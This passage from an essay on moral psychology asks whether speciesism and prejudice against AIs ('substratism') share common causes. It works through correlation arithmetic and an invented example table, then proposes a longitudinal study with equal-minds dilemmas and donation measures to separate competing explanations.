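and the common component accounts for about 10 percent of its variance. *Substratism* reported little or no correlation with other prejudices. If the true figure is .10, substratism has a loading of about .14, and generalized prejudice would produce a correlation between speciesism and substratism of only

.32 × .14 ≈ .04

An essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology compares finding what prejudices have in common to finding that one antibiotic can treat many infections. On these figures, a treatment for generalized prejudice would reduce speciesism somewhat but have almost no effect on substratism.

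Psychologists disagree about whether different prejudices share only one common component. Duckitt and Sibley (2007) asked 212 people to rate 24 groups and found three dimensions of prejudice. They also describe research in which social dominance orientation and right-wing authoritarianism predicted prejudice independently of each other. A study that measured only social dominance orientation could therefore miss another common basis.

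Bergh and Brandt (2022) reviewed this debate in *Generalized Prejudice*. According to Jaeger, their research found some general negativity toward all groups, but also three somewhat distinct prejudices in the United States: against marginalized groups such as immigrants, unconventional groups such as atheists, and privileged groups such as politicians and the rich.

Animals resemble marginalized groups in having little power and low status. AIs also resemble them in some ways, since they have no rights and do what their users ask, but people may associate AIs with rich companies or fear that they will become more powerful than humans. Someone who resents AIs for the same reason that they resent billionaires may not be prejudiced against immigrants or animals. Comparing substratism only with racism and sexism would miss the connection between resentment of AIs and resentment of billionaires.

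People may exclude animals and AIs because neither is their own kind, or because both have low status. Bergh, Akrami and colleagues (2016) tested in seven studies whether generalized prejudice is a dislike of outsiders or of low-status groups. Women and overweight people who scored high on generalized prejudice devalued their own groups, and personality predicted prejudice against low-status groups much better than prejudice against high-status ones. Bergh and colleagues conclude that personality explains the devaluing of marginalized groups, but not of outsiders in general. Psychologists cannot run the same test across species, because only humans complete speciesism questionnaires. They could instead describe high-status and low-status extraterrestrials and see whether speciesist people devalue both.

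The part of an attitude that is specific to one target can still have causes that psychologists find in other attitudes. Meeusen, Barlow and Sibley (2017), in *Generalized and specific components of prejudice*, used data from 4,629 New Zealanders to examine whether threat, contact and neighbourhood make-up predicted general prejudice, prejudice against particular groups, or both. A similar analysis could separate people who feel threatened by most things from people who feel threatened by AI in particular. Only the general sense of threat could help explain why people who exclude AI from moral concern also exclude animals.

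The size of the common component can also change with politics. PsyPost's *Political conservatism increasingly linked to generalized prejudice in the United States* describes research in which the correlation between conservatism and generalized prejudice rose from about .40 in 2004 and 2008 to about .70 in 2016 and 2020. If animal welfare and AI rights both became partisan causes, and speciesism and substratism each came to correlate with conservatism at .50, politics alone would make them correlate at .25. That correlation might come from party loyalty, and psychologists might learn little from it about how people think about nonhuman minds.

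### Why a weak correlation does not rule out a shared process

People can apply the same rule to animals and AIs and still show no correlation between their attitudes toward the two. Suppose four people rate how much chickens and chatbots can feel, from 0 to 100, and each person's moral concern for either one is half their rating of it.

| Invented person | Chickens: feeling | Chickens: concern | Chatbots: feeling | Chatbots: concern |
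|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Ivan | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Jo | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Karim | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **60** | **30** | **10** | **5** |

The correlation between concern for chickens and concern for chatbots is zero because beliefs about the two kinds of mind are unrelated. But one process explains every rating of concern and the whole gap between the averages. If all four people rated chatbots' capacity to feel 50 points higher, average concern for chatbots would rise to 30, the same as for chickens, and the correlation would still be zero.

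Real people do not follow a rule so strictly. If perceived feeling correlated at .70 with concern for each kind of being, and beliefs about animals' and AIs' feelings correlated at .20, the resulting correlation in concern would be

.70 × .20 × .70 ≈ .10

The same process would explain about half the variance in each attitude, although the two attitudes barely correlated. The real figure may be lower. Jacobs and colleagues found that, between participants, perceived mind correlated at only .24 with how wrong participants thought it was to eat animals. If the relationship were equally weak for AIs, doubt about minds would produce a correlation between the two attitudes of no more than .24 × .24, or about .06, even if beliefs about animal minds and AI minds correlated perfectly.

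Researchers looking for a shared process should therefore compare how concern for each target changes with perceived feeling. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* provides an early comparison. In its regression covering all 26 entities, the coefficients for experience were similar for AIs (0.52) and other entities (0.43). A single process would produce similar coefficients, but the other entities included humans and rocks as well as animals, so the 0.43 is not specific to animals.

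Jaeger and Wilks found that general differences between judges explained about as much variance in ratings as interactions between judges and targets. If the two explained exactly the same amount and there were no measurement error, ratings of two targets picked at random would correlate at .50 on average. The correlation for a particular pair, such as pigs and chatbots, could be much lower if people had different reasons for caring about each, or the same reason but different beliefs about them.

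### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers would need to measure both attitudes and their possible causes in the same people over time to separate these explanations. A sample of 5,000 adults would be large enough. If 80 percent returned for each of two later surveys, 3,200 would complete all three, and a correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about .035.

Participants would complete speciesism and substratism scales on different days, each with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items. Each scale would measure whether people give animals' or AIs' interests less weight separately from whether they approve of using them. Piazza recommends two existing statements that come closer to measuring unequal weight than most of the Speciesism Scale does: that an animal's life is "just not of equal value" to a human's, and that human interests should always have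 priority when they conflict with animals' interests. Researchers could write matching statements about AIs that can suffer. They would also measure attitudes to marginalized and privileged human groups, technology, and forests and rivers, to distinguish a specific link between attitudes to animals and AIs from a more general pattern.

Participants would then rate how much several animals, AIs and ordinary objects can feel. The objects would reveal who chooses high numbers for everything.

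The equal-minds dilemmas would be the most important part. Each participant would make several choices between a human and a chimpanzee, and several between a human and a digital human, with the described mental capacities varying each time. After each choice, they would rate how much they thought each individual could feel. Researchers could then estimate how strongly each person favours the human when they see no difference in feeling, without discarding everyone who doubts the descriptions. A strong correlation between this preference in the two sets of dilemmas would be the best evidence of a single preference for humans. Estimates would remain uncertain for people who rate every digital human's capacity to feel at zero, because researchers would have to guess how those people would choose if they believed digital humans could feel.

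To measure behaviour, a study could let participants donate real money to charities for humans, animals and AIs. Participants should receive a separate bonus for each decision. If they divided one fixed sum among the three charities, every dollar given to animals would leave less for AIs. If the three donations also varied equally, the correlations between pairs of them would average −.50, even if the underlying attitudes were unrelated.

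The surveys should be at least a year apart, because Caviola and colleagues found that speciesism scores change little over four weeks. With three surveys, researchers could test whether people who become more concerned about animals than is usual for them later become more concerned about AIs. This would rule out stable traits, such as a warm personality, as the explanation for the link, but a new job or a popular documentary could still affect both attitudes.

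Random assignment would deal with that problem. Between the first and second surveys, researchers could give a random half of participants a course about animals that never mentions machines, and give the rest an unrelated course. *Generalized Prejudice Reduction* (Pajovic and Rodrigues, 2023) argues that if racism, sexism and speciesism have a common root in social dominance orientation, an intervention against one of them should reduce the others by lowering that orientation.

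| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Preference for hierarchy | Controlling for dominance removes the link between speciesism and substratism |
| Width of the moral circle | Concern for strangers, forests and rivers accounts for the link |
| Doubt about minds | Concern rises with perceived feeling at a similar rate for animals and AIs, and the preference for humans disappears when people see equal minds |
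| Preference for humans | The preference remains when people see equal minds, and the same people show it most strongly against chimpanzees and digital humans |
| Attitudes to technology | These attitudes predict concern for AIs much better than speciesism does |
| Response habits | The link nearly disappears with balanced scales and does not appear in the donations |
| Spread from animals to AIs | The course about animals also raises concern for AIs |

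Several of these results could occur together. For example, doubt about minds could explain most of the gap in average concern, while a preference for humans explains why some people exclude both animals and AIs more than others do.

Researchers could begin with a single survey that included both scales and the ratings of minds. With about 1,600 participants, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as small as .07. It would also show whether people who doubt that animals can feel also doubt that AIs can.
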